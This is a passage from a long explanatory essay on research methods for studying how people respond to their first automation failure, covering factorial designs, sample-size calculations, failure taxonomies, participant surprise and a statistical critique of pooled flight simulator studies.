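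Other experiments used only one kind of failure. In a robot-arm simulation that Wickens described in the same lecture, participants practised for several hours with perfect automation, then completed six trials without a failure. On the seventh, the coordinates were wrong, so the guidance led the arm into a table, and the warning about nearby hazards also failed. People using a full autopilot did worse than those who steered along a guidance line. Nobody experienced wrong coordinates as a later failure, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the failure being first from the effects of the wrong guidance and the missing warning.

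In the process-control task in *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance* (Clegg, Vieane and colleagues, 2014), an aid for diagnosing and managing faults failed after several routine faults, then failed again shortly afterwards. Diagnosis and management were significantly worse at the first failure than at the second, and instructions to be more or less attentive made comparatively little difference. But at the second failure people could also use whatever they had just learned about working without the aid, so comparing the two can't isolate surprise, even if both failures are of the same kind.

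### One failure each for 192 people

An air traffic experiment published in 2025 compared several kinds of first failure on a larger scale, using two tools. One highlighted conflicts and near misses between aircraft but left participants to resolve the conflicts. The other resolved conflicts itself, a higher degree of automation because the system does more of the task. Each of the 192 participants had one or both tools and experienced a single failure.

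If the participants were divided equally, each group had 48 people. The reported differences in miss rate fit this, because each equals a whole number of people out of 48.

| Tools during the session | What failed | Difference in miss rate from the first group | Difference in people, of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolving only | Resolving | Reference group | Reference group |
| Highlighting and resolving | Resolving only | −0.08 | 4 fewer |
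| Highlighting and resolving | Both | +0.15 | 7 more |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | +0.42 | 20 more |

We can tell which differences exceed sampling error without knowing the reference group's miss rate. One group had 4 fewer misses than the reference group and another had 20 more, so the reference group must have had between 4 and 28. A difference of 20 people is significant anywhere in that range (p < 0.0001). The widest simple 95% interval for that difference runs from about 23 to 60 percentage points.

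The evidence for the other two differences is much weaker. If the reference group had only 4 misses, the group with 4 fewer had none, and the chi-square test gives p = 0.04 while Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.12. The group with 7 more would then have had 11 misses, giving p = 0.049 by chi-square and 0.09 by Fisher's test. If the reference group had even one more miss, neither difference would be significant by either test. There is better evidence that highlighting helped when only the resolving tool failed, because people with both tools detected that failure 23.6 seconds faster than people with the resolving tool alone.

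The most informative comparison is between the two groups that had both tools, because they experienced the same automation until the critical moment. The resolving tool then failed in both groups, and the highlighting also failed in one of them. The second failure added 23 percentage points to the miss rate, or 11 people, which is significant by both tests whatever the reference group's miss rate was. The two groups differed only in what failed, so neither order nor past experience with the tools can explain the increase.

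Changing the kind of failure can therefore make a difference at least as large as the 19-point gap between first and later events in the simulator studies that Hooey and colleagues pooled. If a researcher had used the double failure first and the single failure later, the 23-point difference would have looked like an effect of order.

The largest difference, 42 points, is harder to interpret because the two groups, one with highlighting only and one with the resolving tool only, had used different automation throughout the session. When their tools failed, neither group had a highlight on the conflict. The researchers attribute the difference to people with highlighting having come to rely on it to show them where to look. If so, the difficulty of a failure depends on which part of the task people have stopped doing as well as on what the display shows at that moment, so an experimenter can't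 measure it just by asking fresh participants how noticeable the conflict is.

A group working by hand would have shown how many people miss the conflict without either tool. The experiment would still have had no later failures, so it could not have estimated a first-failure effect.

### Crossing kind with position

A factorial design can separate the two effects by testing every combination of the kind of failure and whether it is the participant's first. In the simplest version, researchers randomly assign participants to four groups, and everyone experiences one critical failure at the same minute of the session. Two of the groups have already experienced a failure near the start.

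| Critical failure | No earlier failure | Earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | A | B |
| Missing advice | C | D |

Each letter stands for the miss rate at the critical failure. The researcher can calculate three quantities:

effect of position = [(A − B) + (C − D)] / 2

effect of kind = [(A − C) + (B − D)] / 2

interaction = (A − B) − (C − D)

The first formula compares wrong advice only with wrong advice and missing advice only with missing advice, so any difference in difficulty between the two kinds cancels out. For the slow and close conflicts in the earlier example, it gives a position effect of zero. The interaction shows whether being first matters more for one kind of failure than for the other.

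These quantities don't all need the same sample size. Let v be the variance of one person's yes-or-no answer, and assume for simplicity that v is the same in every group. The miss rate of a group of n people then has variance v/n. When a researcher subtracts one group's rate from another's, the variances add.

A study with N people in two groups has N/2 in each, so the variance of the difference is:

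2v/N + 2v/N = 4v/N

With the same N people in four groups, each group has N/4, and each miss rate has variance 4v/N. The interaction combines all four rates, so its variance is:

4 × 4v/N = 16v/N

To estimate the interaction as precisely as a simple two-group difference, the researcher needs four times as many people in total. If the interaction is half as large as that difference, the researcher needs sixteen times as many, because halving an effect quadruples the required sample.

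Estimating the average effect of position takes far fewer participants. The estimate also combines all four rates, but the formula halves the result, which divides the variance by four, to 4v/N, the same as in a two-group study.

The table applies this to the 19-point difference used earlier, for 80% power.

| Quantity | Size | People in total |
|---|---|---|
| Position effect, one kind of failure | 19 points | 204 |
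| Average position effect, two kinds | 19 points | 204 |
| Interaction | 19 points | About 820 |
| Interaction | 9.5 points | About 3,300 |

An interaction as small as 9.5 points would not be unusual. It would occur if being first added 19 points to the miss rate for wrong advice and 9.5 points for missing advice. Detecting it would cost about €230,000 in payments at €70 per person, the rate in the spacecraft experiment. An experiment with 192 people, the size of the 2025 air traffic study, would have 80% power only if the interaction were about 39 points or larger.

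Averaging over kinds of failure makes the effect harder to detect if it occurs with only one kind. Suppose being first adds 19 points for wrong advice and nothing for missing advice. The average is then 9.5 points, and the study again needs about 820 people to detect it. A researcher who cares mainly about wrong advice would do better to study only that kind, with 204 people, and draw conclusions only about it.

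### What the four groups still leave open

An interaction in percentage points can also arise because one kind of failure is harder to notice. Suppose 60% of people miss wrong advice when it is the first failure and 40% miss it later, and that the rates for missing advice are 15% and 10%. Being first adds 20 points for wrong advice and 5 for missing advice, so the interaction is 15 points. But people are 1.5 times as likely to miss a first failure in both cases, so a researcher who compares ratios will find no interaction. Either scale is valid, but the researcher should choose one before seeing the data, or use a pilot study to make the two failures about equally hard to notice.

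Experimenters also need to vary the kind of earlier failure. The results of Bahner and colleagues suggest that an earlier missed alarm may leave people almost as unprepared for wrong advice as no earlier failure. An experimenter can test this by comparing people who have experienced no earlier failure, one of the same kind as the critical failure, or one of the other kind. With two kinds of critical failure, this makes six groups. If only an earlier failure of the same kind prepares people, they may experience several failures over a career that are effectively first ones.

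People may also be more likely to discover earlier wrong advice than an earlier missed alarm, so an interaction could arise because fewer people in the missed-alarm group learned of their earlier failure. The experimenter could tell everyone about the failure afterwards, but would then be testing the effect of an explained failure, which may be a stronger warning than operators get at work.

When the question is not about first failures, within-person designs need far fewer participants. Tan and colleagues needed only 60 people to test twelve combinations of conditions, which included two kinds of error (false alarms and misses), because each participant could contribute to all twelve. But Mole and colleagues warned that repeating a small number of failure types can make people highly practised at handling them.

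Researchers are beginning to treat experience and error type as separate variables in related work. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) is about how well people estimate a decision aid's reliability as their exposure to it and the noticeability of its errors vary. Judging reliability is different from detecting errors, because someone can correctly estimate that an aid is right 95% of the time and still miss an error when it occurs.

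### What counts as an automation failure?

To use a factorial design, a researcher must first decide which events count as failures and which are of the same kind. Human factors researchers disagree about both. Part of the disagreement came from Jamieson and Skraaning's nuclear control-room experiment, in which a pressure relief valve stuck open and prevented an automated procedure from continuing. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues objected that this was a failure of the valve, not the automation.

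In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that defining automation failure too narrowly or too broadly limits what models of human performance can explain. A narrow definition covers only malfunctions of the automation itself. In his 2021 lecture, Wickens used a broader definition that includes software bugs, dead batteries, and automation that behaves in ways its user did not expect.

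After reviewing three aviation events, Skraaning and Jamieson proposed three main categories:

- Elementary failures are isolated faults in the automation, such as a programming error or a loss of power.
- Systemic failures arise in the sensors, equipment and functions on which the automation depends. For example, a faulty sensor may trigger an automatic action at the wrong time.
- Interaction breakdowns come from a mismatch between the design and the person using it, such as a mode of operation that the operator can't see.

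They listed human and organisational mistakes separately, including switching the automation off by accident. A stuck valve that blocks an automated procedure would be a systemic failure under this scheme, so the nuclear experiment would count.

Fifteen commentaries followed, and many proposed different boundaries. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) proposed four classes based on the mechanisms by which people and automation interact. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, argued for looking at failures within a whole system of people and machines, which in the nuclear experiment would include the crew and the valve as well as the automated procedure.

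*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) emphasizes the information the interface gives the crew, including when automation works as designed but still contributes to an accident. In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Chiou (2024) defended having several definitions for different purposes. She thought a taxonomy might not directly help prevent failures but could help people find hazards when testing a system.

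The most important objection for measuring first failures was that nobody had shown that the category of a failure affects how people respond to it. If a programming error and a broken sensor produce the same wrong message, a participant who sees only the message has no reason to respond differently to the two. Another objection was that the categories overlap. Misleading advice could be an elementary failure if a bug caused it, or an interaction breakdown if poor design did.

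Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had sorted failures by shared mechanisms, not by their effects on operators, and accepted that failures in different categories might affect people similarly. They were using simulator studies to find out whether systemic failures cause particular difficulties. They revised the taxonomy but kept its purpose, which was to get researchers to stage a wider range of realistic failures. One commentary supported this aim, finding that only two of 93 failure events from driving studies were systemic under the taxonomy.

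The cause of a failure could matter if operators can learn it. A pilot who knows that a sensor becomes unreliable in ice can watch it more closely in icy weather, but a participant who sees an alarm fail at random can learn only that it sometimes fails. The first systemic failure might therefore be especially hard to diagnose, and later ones easier once the operator recognises the conditions, while responses to random software errors might not improve in this way. Testing this requires an experiment that varies both the kind of failure and its position in the sequence, because a study of first failures alone would show only the initial difficulty.

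The nuclear experiment also shows how easily a debate about the kind of failure can become one about the order of failures. Eight crews each worked through four scenarios with different degrees of automation, and a valve stuck open in every scenario. A critic objected that crews would hardly have been surprised after the first scenario. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the valves and the disturbances around them varied, and that some crews still failed to find the solution or found it late. That is good evidence that the later scenarios remained difficult, but it doesn't show that being first made no difference. Because the order was randomised, only about two crews would have met each degree of automation in their first scenario, far too few to check for an effect of being first.

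The definition of failure determines which studies a reviewer can combine. A narrow definition includes a wrong diagnosis and a missed conflict but excludes the stuck valve. A broad one allows all three to be averaged together, along with cases where automation worked as designed but surprised its user. If the harder kinds of failure are more common among first failures than later ones, the combined data will show a first-failure effect even if none of the individual tasks has one. For comparing miss rates, it makes sense to group failures first by what the participant could see and had to do, and then by technical cause.

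The definition of failure can change which failure was first. If the slight swerves in the driving experiment by Ebinger and colleagues count as failures, a reviewer would have to move all 40 drivers from the first-failure group to the later-failure group.

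## Are participants surprised by a failure in an experiment?

Even when everyone agrees which failure came first, the participant may have expected it. Someone who has spent an hour waiting for something to go wrong can't show how people respond to a surprise.

Researchers often infer surprise from the order of events. Wickens and colleagues, for example, pooled flight simulator studies and counted only the first off-nominal event in an experiment as truly surprising. A reviewer working from published papers has few other ways to judge surprise, but the order of events doesn't show what the pilots were thinking. For events inside the cockpit, pilots missed 41% of first events and 41% of later ones, so either surprise made no difference there or the order of events was a poor guide to it.

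Suspicion can hide much of a real effect even if only some participants are suspicious. Suppose 50% of surprised people miss a failure, but only 20% of people who expect one do. If 40% of the participants are suspicious and expect a failure, the miss rate at the first failure is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38%. The difference between the first failure and a later one that everyone expects shrinks from 30 percentage points to 18. To reach 80% power, the experiment then needs 99 people per group instead of 39.

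### What gives the failure away

Participants may start to suspect a failure when they read the consent form. Volunteers have a right to know what they are agreeing to, but if the form describes a study of how people supervise automation, they may infer that the automation will need supervising. A vaguer form helps only a little, because people expect something to happen in an experiment, and few would believe they are being paid just to watch a machine work perfectly for two hours.

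Professional pilots may also fail to treat a simulator as a real aircraft. Bürki-Cohen discussed how to reduce this "simulator mindset" in *Technical Challenges of Upset Recovery Training*. Small details contribute to it. For example, one instructor often has to play every voice on the radio and may hold back calls until the crew has finished another task. Bürki-Cohen advised keeping pilots busy with realistic tasks and distractions before the surprise, and not freezing the simulation, opening the door or letting anyone have a snack during the flight.

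How often something goes wrong during an experiment also affects how much participants expect a failure. Foyle and Hooey (2003), in *Improving Evaluation and System Design Through the Use of Off-Nominal Testing*, described two planned tests of alerting systems, one with an alert due on about 90% of trials and the other with an alert due on every trial. Participants in such a test would be looking for problems from the start. Foyle and Hooey recommended making 80–90% of trials normal, so that people use the system as they usually would instead of helping to debug it. Even then, a session of 20 trials would contain two to four abnormal events, and only the first could be a first failure.

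Participants may need to see an event in training to know how to respond to it, but seeing it can also lead them to expect it. In their simulations of airport taxiing, Foyle and Hooey showed pilots the taxiway stop lights during training, because these lights are not standardised and a pilot who didn't know what they meant might fail to brake for that reason alone. They advised against showing an aircraft cutting across the pilot's route, since any pilot would know to brake. They estimated that pilots who saw more than two or three such crossings in a day would start to anticipate them and scan the view differently.

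Questions about trust can also make participants suspect that the automation might fail. Griffiths and colleagues argued that their regular pauses for ratings didn't prompt participants to expect a failure, because only 20% of the pauses preceded one. This is a good argument that the pauses didn't reveal when a failure was coming, but someone who has to rate their trust in the automation 30 times may well conclude that it doesn't deserve complete trust. This matters less in that experiment, where each person met six failures, than in one where the whole result depends on a single failure.

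### When participants take perfection as a rule

Removing every hint of failure may create the opposite problem. If an air traffic tool resolves every conflict during training and nobody mentions errors, participants may conclude that conflicts are the tool's job and accepting new aircraft is theirs. When the tool then misses a conflict, they miss it too, because they are following the rules as they understood them. A participant might also notice the conflict but assume that the simulator has a bug. Real controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft, so a miss of this kind is weak evidence of how they would respond.

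Participants also arrive with different beliefs about automation. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a "perfect automation schema", a tendency to see automation as infallible. One questionnaire divides it into high expectations of automation and the all-or-none belief that a system either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. The two are only weakly related, and in the study that introduced the questionnaire, only the all-or-none belief predicted how far trust fell after an error. Two people who read the same instructions may therefore be surprised to different degrees. An experimenter could measure these beliefs, but asking about them just before the session would draw attention to errors, and answers given afterwards would partly reflect the participant's reaction to the failure. It would be safer to ask some weeks earlier, among unrelated questions.

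### How much difference do instructions make?

Many experimenters tell participants that the automation is good but imperfect, and small differences in wording can suggest very different failure rates. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants used an aid that recommended plans for uncrewed vehicles. The instructions called it "highly reliable" for one group, with errors that might be occasional, and "only reasonably reliable" for the other, with errors that might be relatively common. The aid was right 90% of the time for the first group and 65% for the second, so any difference between the groups could come from the instructions or from experience with the aid.

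In an air traffic experiment first published online in 2021, Bowden and colleagues varied only the instructions, which led some participants to expect low reliability from the automation. Those participants were better at detecting the single conflict it missed. The automation's actual record can't explain this difference, because it was the same for everyone.

This result means that miss rates from different studies may not be comparable. Two laboratories could use the same task, reliable run and failure, and still get different miss rates because one described its automation to participants as excellent and the other as adequate.

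It is less clear what the instructions changed. People who expect failures may check more often, or they may just be more willing to intervene when unsure. To tell these apart, a researcher also has to count unnecessary interventions, such as separating two aircraft that would have passed safely.

### The same stall, announced and unannounced

Aviation researchers have tested the effect of foreknowledge more directly. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes an experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams with 18 Boeing 747 pilots. All 18 responded correctly to emergencies presented as they had practised them in training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in unfamiliar forms. The unfamiliar versions may have been harder, however, and the researchers did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised.

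In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) avoided the first problem by giving 20 pilots exactly the same event twice: an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings lose lift. The pilots first learned the recovery procedure and practised on eight upsets, including four stalls. The researchers then began the two test flights without telling the pilots that the practice was over. In both flights, a strong tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, causing the stall.

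Before one flight, the researchers told the pilot to expect a stall when crossing a landmark after three minutes. Before the other, they said that a new part of the experiment, about illusions of movement, was starting, and asked the pilot to climb at the landmark and pay attention to the sensation. The stall began about five seconds before the landmark, while the pilot was looking down to rate motion sickness on a scale beside the throttle. Some pilots had the announced stall first, and others had the unannounced one first.

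| | Announced stall | Unannounced stall |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lowered the nose promptly and for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim control to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Average response time | 2.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Average surprise rating, from 0 to 10 | 1.4 | 8.4 |

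Fourteen pilots met fewer of the four criteria in the unannounced stall, six met the same number, and none met more. If the announcement made no difference, the chance that all 14 changes would go in the same direction would be about 1 in 8,000. Knowing the stall was coming therefore had a large effect, even on experienced pilots who had practised the procedure that day.

The doubled response time is weaker evidence because the pilots were looking away from their instruments only in the unannounced stall. Landman and colleagues warned that this distraction probably affected the times. It may also have contributed to the missed steps, since a pilot who looks up late has more to correct at once. Asking for a sickness rating in both flights would have removed this confound.

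The order of the two flights made no significant difference, although a study of 20 pilots could have missed a moderate one. Some pilots had just recovered from an identical stall and were still surprised by the next one, because they thought they were doing something else. So an event can surprise people even when it isn't the first of its kind, although a first failure doesn't always surprise them. Because repeated events can still be surprising, each pilot could take part in both conditions.

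A stall is not an automation failure, and its warning is very hard to miss because it shakes the control column. The experiment measured how well pilots responded to an event they had noticed, not how many would miss a silent failure, although expectation can affect that too. *Managing Startle and Surprise in the Cockpit* (Landman, 2019) reported experiments that misled people about which way an aircraft was tilting. Some then misread the instrument that showed the tilt and steered the wrong way, too quickly for shock to be the cause. People who expect a correct diagnosis might misread a gauge in the same way, which could explain why some students in the spacecraft experiment opened every reading and still followed the wrong advice.

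### Asking people whether they were surprised

Researchers can ask participants after the failure whether they expected it. Landman and colleagues waited to ask until both flights were over, because asking after the first would have made pilots suspicious during the second. All 20 pilots said they had not expected an upset at the landmark in the unannounced flight.

Such answers are open to hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that we saw it coming. Participants may also give the answer they think the researcher wants, particularly if they have just learned that the researcher misled them. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap as wide as that between 1.4 and 8.4. The pilots' skin conductance, which rises with arousal, also increased more in the unannounced stall, though their heart rate did not. But in a typical first-failure experiment, each person rates only one failure,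 and a surprise rating of 6 out of 10 is hard to interpret without a comparison.

Surprise is also hard to measure when the failure is silent, because participants who never notice it can't say how much it surprised them. The ratings then come only from those who noticed, who may have been the least surprised.

Excluding everyone who claims to have expected the failure can bias the result. Suppose 50 of 100 people miss a failure that nobody expected. Afterwards, 20 of the 50 who caught it and 5 of the 50 who missed it say they had suspected something. Excluding those 25 people leaves 45 misses among 75, so the miss rate rises from 50% to 60% purely because of hindsight.

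An experimenter can avoid hindsight by questioning a separate group, who go through the same consent form, training and reliable run but stop just before the failure. They then estimate how likely the automation is to make an error in the next ten minutes. Their answers show how much the procedure leads people to expect a failure, though not which individuals in the main experiment were suspicious. Asking a separate group also avoids alerting anyone who is about to experience the failure.

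### Deception and a limited supply of pilots

Landman and colleagues kept their secret by telling pilots about a second half of the experiment that did not exist. They even asked the pilots beforehand about their experience of spatial disorientation to make the story more believable. Several pilots remarked afterwards on how well this had worked. An experimenter can also keep a failure secret without lying, by saying that the automation is imperfect and not mentioning when it will fail. Announcing that it never fails is harder to justify, because this is a lie about what participants have to judge and encourages them to treat perfection as a rule.

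After deceiving participants, researchers normally owe them an explanation, called a debriefing. But debriefed participants can warn later ones about the failure, especially if they are students on the same course or pilots at the same airline. If people in every condition are equally likely to be warned, random assignment still keeps the comparison fair, but the effect shrinks because fewer people are surprised. Researchers can ask participants to keep quiet, or send the full explanation after the last session. They can also check whether later participants missed the failure less often than earlier ones, although a small study would detect only a large difference.

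Debriefing also makes participants hard to use again. Someone who has been through one staged failure will be on guard in the next experiment, and Landman and colleagues excluded pilots with experience of similar studies. This hardly matters with undergraduates, since new ones arrive every year, but specialists are scarce. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested military operators who search for undersea threats and were available only during a limited training period. The researchers had no time to test tired operators without the automation, so they used an earlier study for comparison. Researchers might get only one attempt at a first-failure experiment with such people, so it makes sense to test the cover story and the wording on students first.

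### Should experimenters warn participants?

The argument for warning participants is that real operators already know from training that their systems can fail, and monitoring the system is part of their job. A warning gives participants the same basic knowledge and makes it clear that they are responsible for catching errors. It doesn't remove the problem under study, since some of the students warned by Reichenbach, Bahner and their colleagues still missed their first failure. But neither experiment had an unwarned group, so we don't know how many more people would have missed the failure without a warning.

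The argument against warning participants is that a warning means something different in a laboratory. A controller may know that a tool can fail without expecting it to fail that afternoon, but a volunteer who hears the same warning at the start of a two-hour session may reasonably expect a failure before the end. If the real tool fails once in 1,000 hours of use, that volunteer expects failures about 500 times as often as the controller should. The experiment would then underestimate how often controllers miss failures.

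A brief, general warning still seems the better default, because without one, participants may miss the failure simply because they misunderstood the job. Experimenters should mention that errors are possible without describing them, since a detailed description would help participants know what to look for. If there are enough participants, experimenters can vary the warning, as Bowden and colleagues did, and measure its effect. In either case, they should publish the exact instructions, because readers can't judge from the miss rate alone how unexpected the failure was.

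## How much more often are first failures missed when studies are pooled?

Most simulator studies of surprise are small, but combining them gives a larger sample. A NASA-funded team did this for off-nominal events in flight simulators and found miss rates of 48% for first events and 29% for later ones, the rates used in the earlier sample-size calculations. Hooey and colleagues and Wickens and colleagues published the main results in 2009. *Identification of Pilot Performance Parameters for Human Performance Models of Off-Nominal Events*, a longer report by Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2010), includes the raw counts, which can be used to check how much of the difference comes from an event being first.

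### How the team combined the studies

The team searched journals, conference proceedings and NASA's own archive and found more than 80 studies. They kept those in which pilots had no training for the event and no hint that it might happen. The event also had to be rare and have a clear beginning, and the pilot's response had to be something measurable, such as a button press or a spoken report. That left 34 studies, of which 26 reported how many events pilots missed.

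The team then added up the misses and the events across studies. If 1 of 5 pilots missed an event in one study and 30 of 50 missed it in another, the pooled miss rate is 31 of 55, or 56%. Averaging the two studies' miss rates (20% and 60%) would give 40%, but would give the 5 pilots as much influence as the 50. Finally, the team compared the totals for different conditions with a chi-square test.

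They had first treated each study's miss rate as a single data point. This worked badly because the smallest studies had very erratic miss rates and some comparisons had only one or two studies on one side. Counting events instead of studies gave them a much larger sample and more statistical power, but only if each event is a separate piece of evidence.

Wickens and colleagues also used a significance level of 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05, which doubles the risk of a false positive. They thought the added risk was justified because they would miss fewer real effects in an exploratory analysis of a small literature.

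### Outside the window and inside the cockpit

| Where the event occurred | First event missed | Later event missed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 94 of 195 (48%) | 181 of 625 (29%) | 19 points |
| Outside the window | 80 of 161 (50%) | 92 of 406 (23%) | 27 points |
| Inside the cockpit | 14 of 34 (41%) | 89 of 219 (41%) | Less than 1 point |

Pilots missed half of the first outside events, which is striking because every event was clearly visible to a pilot who looked in the right place. Outside events made up 83% of first events and 65% of later ones, but this difference doesn't explain the overall gap, which would still be about 19 points if both groups had the same mix of locations.

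The true gap could be larger. Some papers reported only the total misses for pilots who had met several events, and the team used those totals. If the team counted some of these totals as later events, that group would include a few first events, making the two groups look more alike.

The cockpit result is harder to explain, and the two papers offer different reasons. Hooey and colleagues suggested that pilots bring expectations from real flying. Warning lights come on far more often than aircraft appear on the runway, so even the first cockpit event in a simulator might not surprise them much. Wickens and colleagues found the result somewhat surprising and suspected that the studies of first and later cockpit events differed in other ways that hid an effect.

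The first explanation accounts for the lack of a difference but not for the high miss rate. Pilots missed 41% of cockpit events both times. If they had half expected these events, they might have caught most of them, as they did with later events outside. Perhaps a small change on a crowded instrument panel is hard to notice even when a pilot knows such changes happen, so having seen an earlier event wouldn't help much.

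Chance is a third possibility, since there were only 34 first events in the cockpit. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a miss rate about 16 points lower at the first event to one 18 points higher, so the cockpit data are compatible with an effect almost as large as the overall one. They fit less well with the 27-point effect for events outside the cockpit, and Wickens and colleagues found that the effect of order differed significantly between the two locations (p < 0.01).

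### The highway in the sky

A highway-in-the-sky display shows the planned route as a path to fly along. In all the pooled studies, it was on the instrument panel, and it seems to hold pilots' attention there. Pilots with the display missed 45% of events outside the aircraft, compared with 22% for pilots without it.

The display was much more common in studies of first events, and that difference alone could distort the comparison. As an invented example, suppose pilots miss 55% of events with the display and 30% without it, whether or not the event is their first.

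| | Share with the display | Share without it | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First events | 70% | 30% | 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 30% = 47.5% |
| Later events | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 30% = 35% |

The pooled totals show a gap of 12.5 points, although being first makes no difference. This distortion equals the difference in how common the display is (50 points) multiplied by the extra misses the display causes (25 points).

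In the real data, pilots had the display for 91 of the 149 first outside events that the team classified by display, or 61%. Wickens and colleagues acknowledged that this had probably raised the miss rate for first events. Their list of studies suggests that the imbalance was as large as it could be, because none of the nine studies that supplied later events used the display. If so, the fair comparison is between first and later outside events without it:

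- First events: 19 of 58 missed (33%)
- Later events: 92 of 406 missed (23%)

The gap shrinks from 27 points to 10. The p-value is 0.09, which is significant at the team's level of 0.1 but not at 0.05, and the 95% interval runs from 1 point fewer misses at the first event to 23 points more. Detecting a difference between 33% and 23% with 80% power would require about 315 people per group, three times as many as for the original 48% and 29%.

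But 10 points may be too low, because the comparison by display leaves out 12 of the 161 first outside events, and pilots missed 11 of those 12. If all 12 pilots were flying without the display, the miss rate for first events without it rises to 30 of 70 (43%) and the gap to 20 points (p < 0.001), which would make the evidence for an effect strong instead of weak.

The gap could also be smaller. A third paper from the project, *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009), reported a miss rate of 26% instead of 33% for first outside events without the highway display, which would reduce the gap to about 3 points. However, 33% is the better figure because the raw counts in the full report support it.

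Pilots flying with a head-up display offer another check, because hardly any of them also had the highway display. They showed no sign of a first-event effect, missing 19 of 51 first events (37%) and 47 of 118 later ones (40%). Pilots without a head-up display missed 48% of first events and 28% of later ones. The effect may disappear without the highway display, or the head-up display's symbols may hide an aircraft on the runway even from a pilot who expects it. The interval for the 169 events with a head-up display is also wide, from roughly 18 points fewer misses at the first event to 13 points more.

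### First and later events from different studies

The highway display is the one confound the team recorded, but there may be others. According to the team's list, nine of the studies supplied only first events, six supplied only later ones and three supplied both. Most of the comparison is therefore between different experiments, with different pilots, simulators and events. Gore and colleagues gave the example that if the studies with a certain display also happened to use more experienced pilots, the pooled data would mix the effect of the display with the effect of experience.

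Adding up totals can mislead even when every study has both groups. Rücker and Schumacher (2008), in *Simpson's paradox visualized*, described 42 clinical trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. A standard meta-analysis, which compares patients within each trial and then averages those comparisons, found more heart attacks among people taking the drug, with odds about 1.4 times as high. But when they added up all the patients, the drug appeared slightly protective, with 86 heart attacks among 15,556 people taking it (0.55%) and 72 among 12,277 people in the comparison groups (0.59%).

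The reversal arose because many trials put far more people on the drug than in the comparison group, and those trials tended to have few heart attacks, often because they followed patients only briefly. When the trials were added together, the short follow-up made the drug look safer. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

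Such reversals are uncommon in medicine. Rücker and Schumacher checked 157 other meta-analyses and found that adding up the totals reversed the direction of the effect in nine, none of which had a significant effect to begin with. This offers little reassurance about the flight studies, because clinical trials usually have groups of similar size, while most of the flight studies had only one group. A standard meta-analysis comparing first and later events could use only the three studies that supplied both.

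### How many independent answers are there in 820 events?

The chi-square test treats the 820 events as independent, like coin tosses, but they are not, because pilots in the same study meet the same event in the same simulator after the same briefing. If the aircraft on the runway is hard to see, most of them will miss it. Some pilots also contributed several later events, and a pilot who rarely looks outside may miss them all. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, warns of the same problem in trials that assign whole clinics or schools to a treatment, since people within each one tend to respond alike.

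At the extreme, if everyone in a study always gave the same answer, 50 pilots would tell us no more than one. The usual correction multiplies the variance of a study's miss rate by:

1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here n is the number of answers in the study, and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same study. ρ is zero if every study has the same true miss rate, and it grows as the studies differ more. Researchers often have to guess ρ. The plan for one medical review, *Glycaemic control for patients with severe acute brain injury*, uses a default of 0.1 for trials that don't report a value.

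The table shows the correction applied to the overall comparison of 48% with 29%, assuming that the first events came from 12 studies of equal size and the later events from nine. The second column shows how much true miss rates would have to vary between studies to produce each correlation.

| Correlation (ρ) | Standard deviation between studies | Chi-square | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 24.7 | Below 0.000001 |
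| 0.05 | 11 points | 10.3 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 15 points | 6.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 21 points | 3.8 | 0.053 |

With a correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same study, the 625 later events contain as much information as 80 independent answers, and the 195 first events as much as 77. The later events lose more information because there were more of them per study, about 69 compared with 16 first events.

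A standard deviation of 15 points between studies seems quite plausible. Miss rates varied widely even between experiments with the same simulated spacecraft, and the flight studies used different aircraft, tasks and events. The difference between first and later events would probably remain after a moderate correction, but the evidence for it is far weaker than it appears from a chi-square of 24.7. This correction also doesn't account for the effect of the highway display, so the 10-point gap without that display becomes even less certain.

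Simple pooling, which adds up the patients from all trials, can be misleading. In *Performance of several types of beta-binomial models in comparison to standard approaches*, Felsch, Beckmann and colleagues (2022) simulated medical reviews of 2 to 10 trials and analysed them in several ways, including simple pooling. When the treatment had no effect, the 95% intervals from simple pooling contained the true value at most 82% of the time.

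One alternative, a beta-binomial model, did better by letting each study have its own miss rate. It doesn't rely on comparing groups within the same study, so a researcher could in principle apply it to the flight data. It would give intervals that better reflect the uncertainty, but it couldn't separate the effect of order from that of the highway display.

Gore and colleagues did allow for differences between studies when they analysed response times. Three studies had timed responses to both first and later events, with 281 responses in total. Pilots took 2.62 seconds on average to respond to a first event and 1.50 seconds to a later one. The test compared first and later events within each study and counted each study as one observation, so the sample size was three and the p-value was 0.25. This comparison is fairer than the one for misses because differences between the studies largely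 cancel out. It also found that pilots did worse on first events, but three studies are too few to rule out chance.

The choice of comparisons may also have exaggerated the effect. Wickens and colleagues needed clear differences to test a computer model of pilots' attention, and they said they selected contrasts that were powerful and highly significant. A difference chosen partly for its size tends to be smaller in new data, for the same reason that significant results from small studies tend to be too large.

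### One chi-square value, two comparisons

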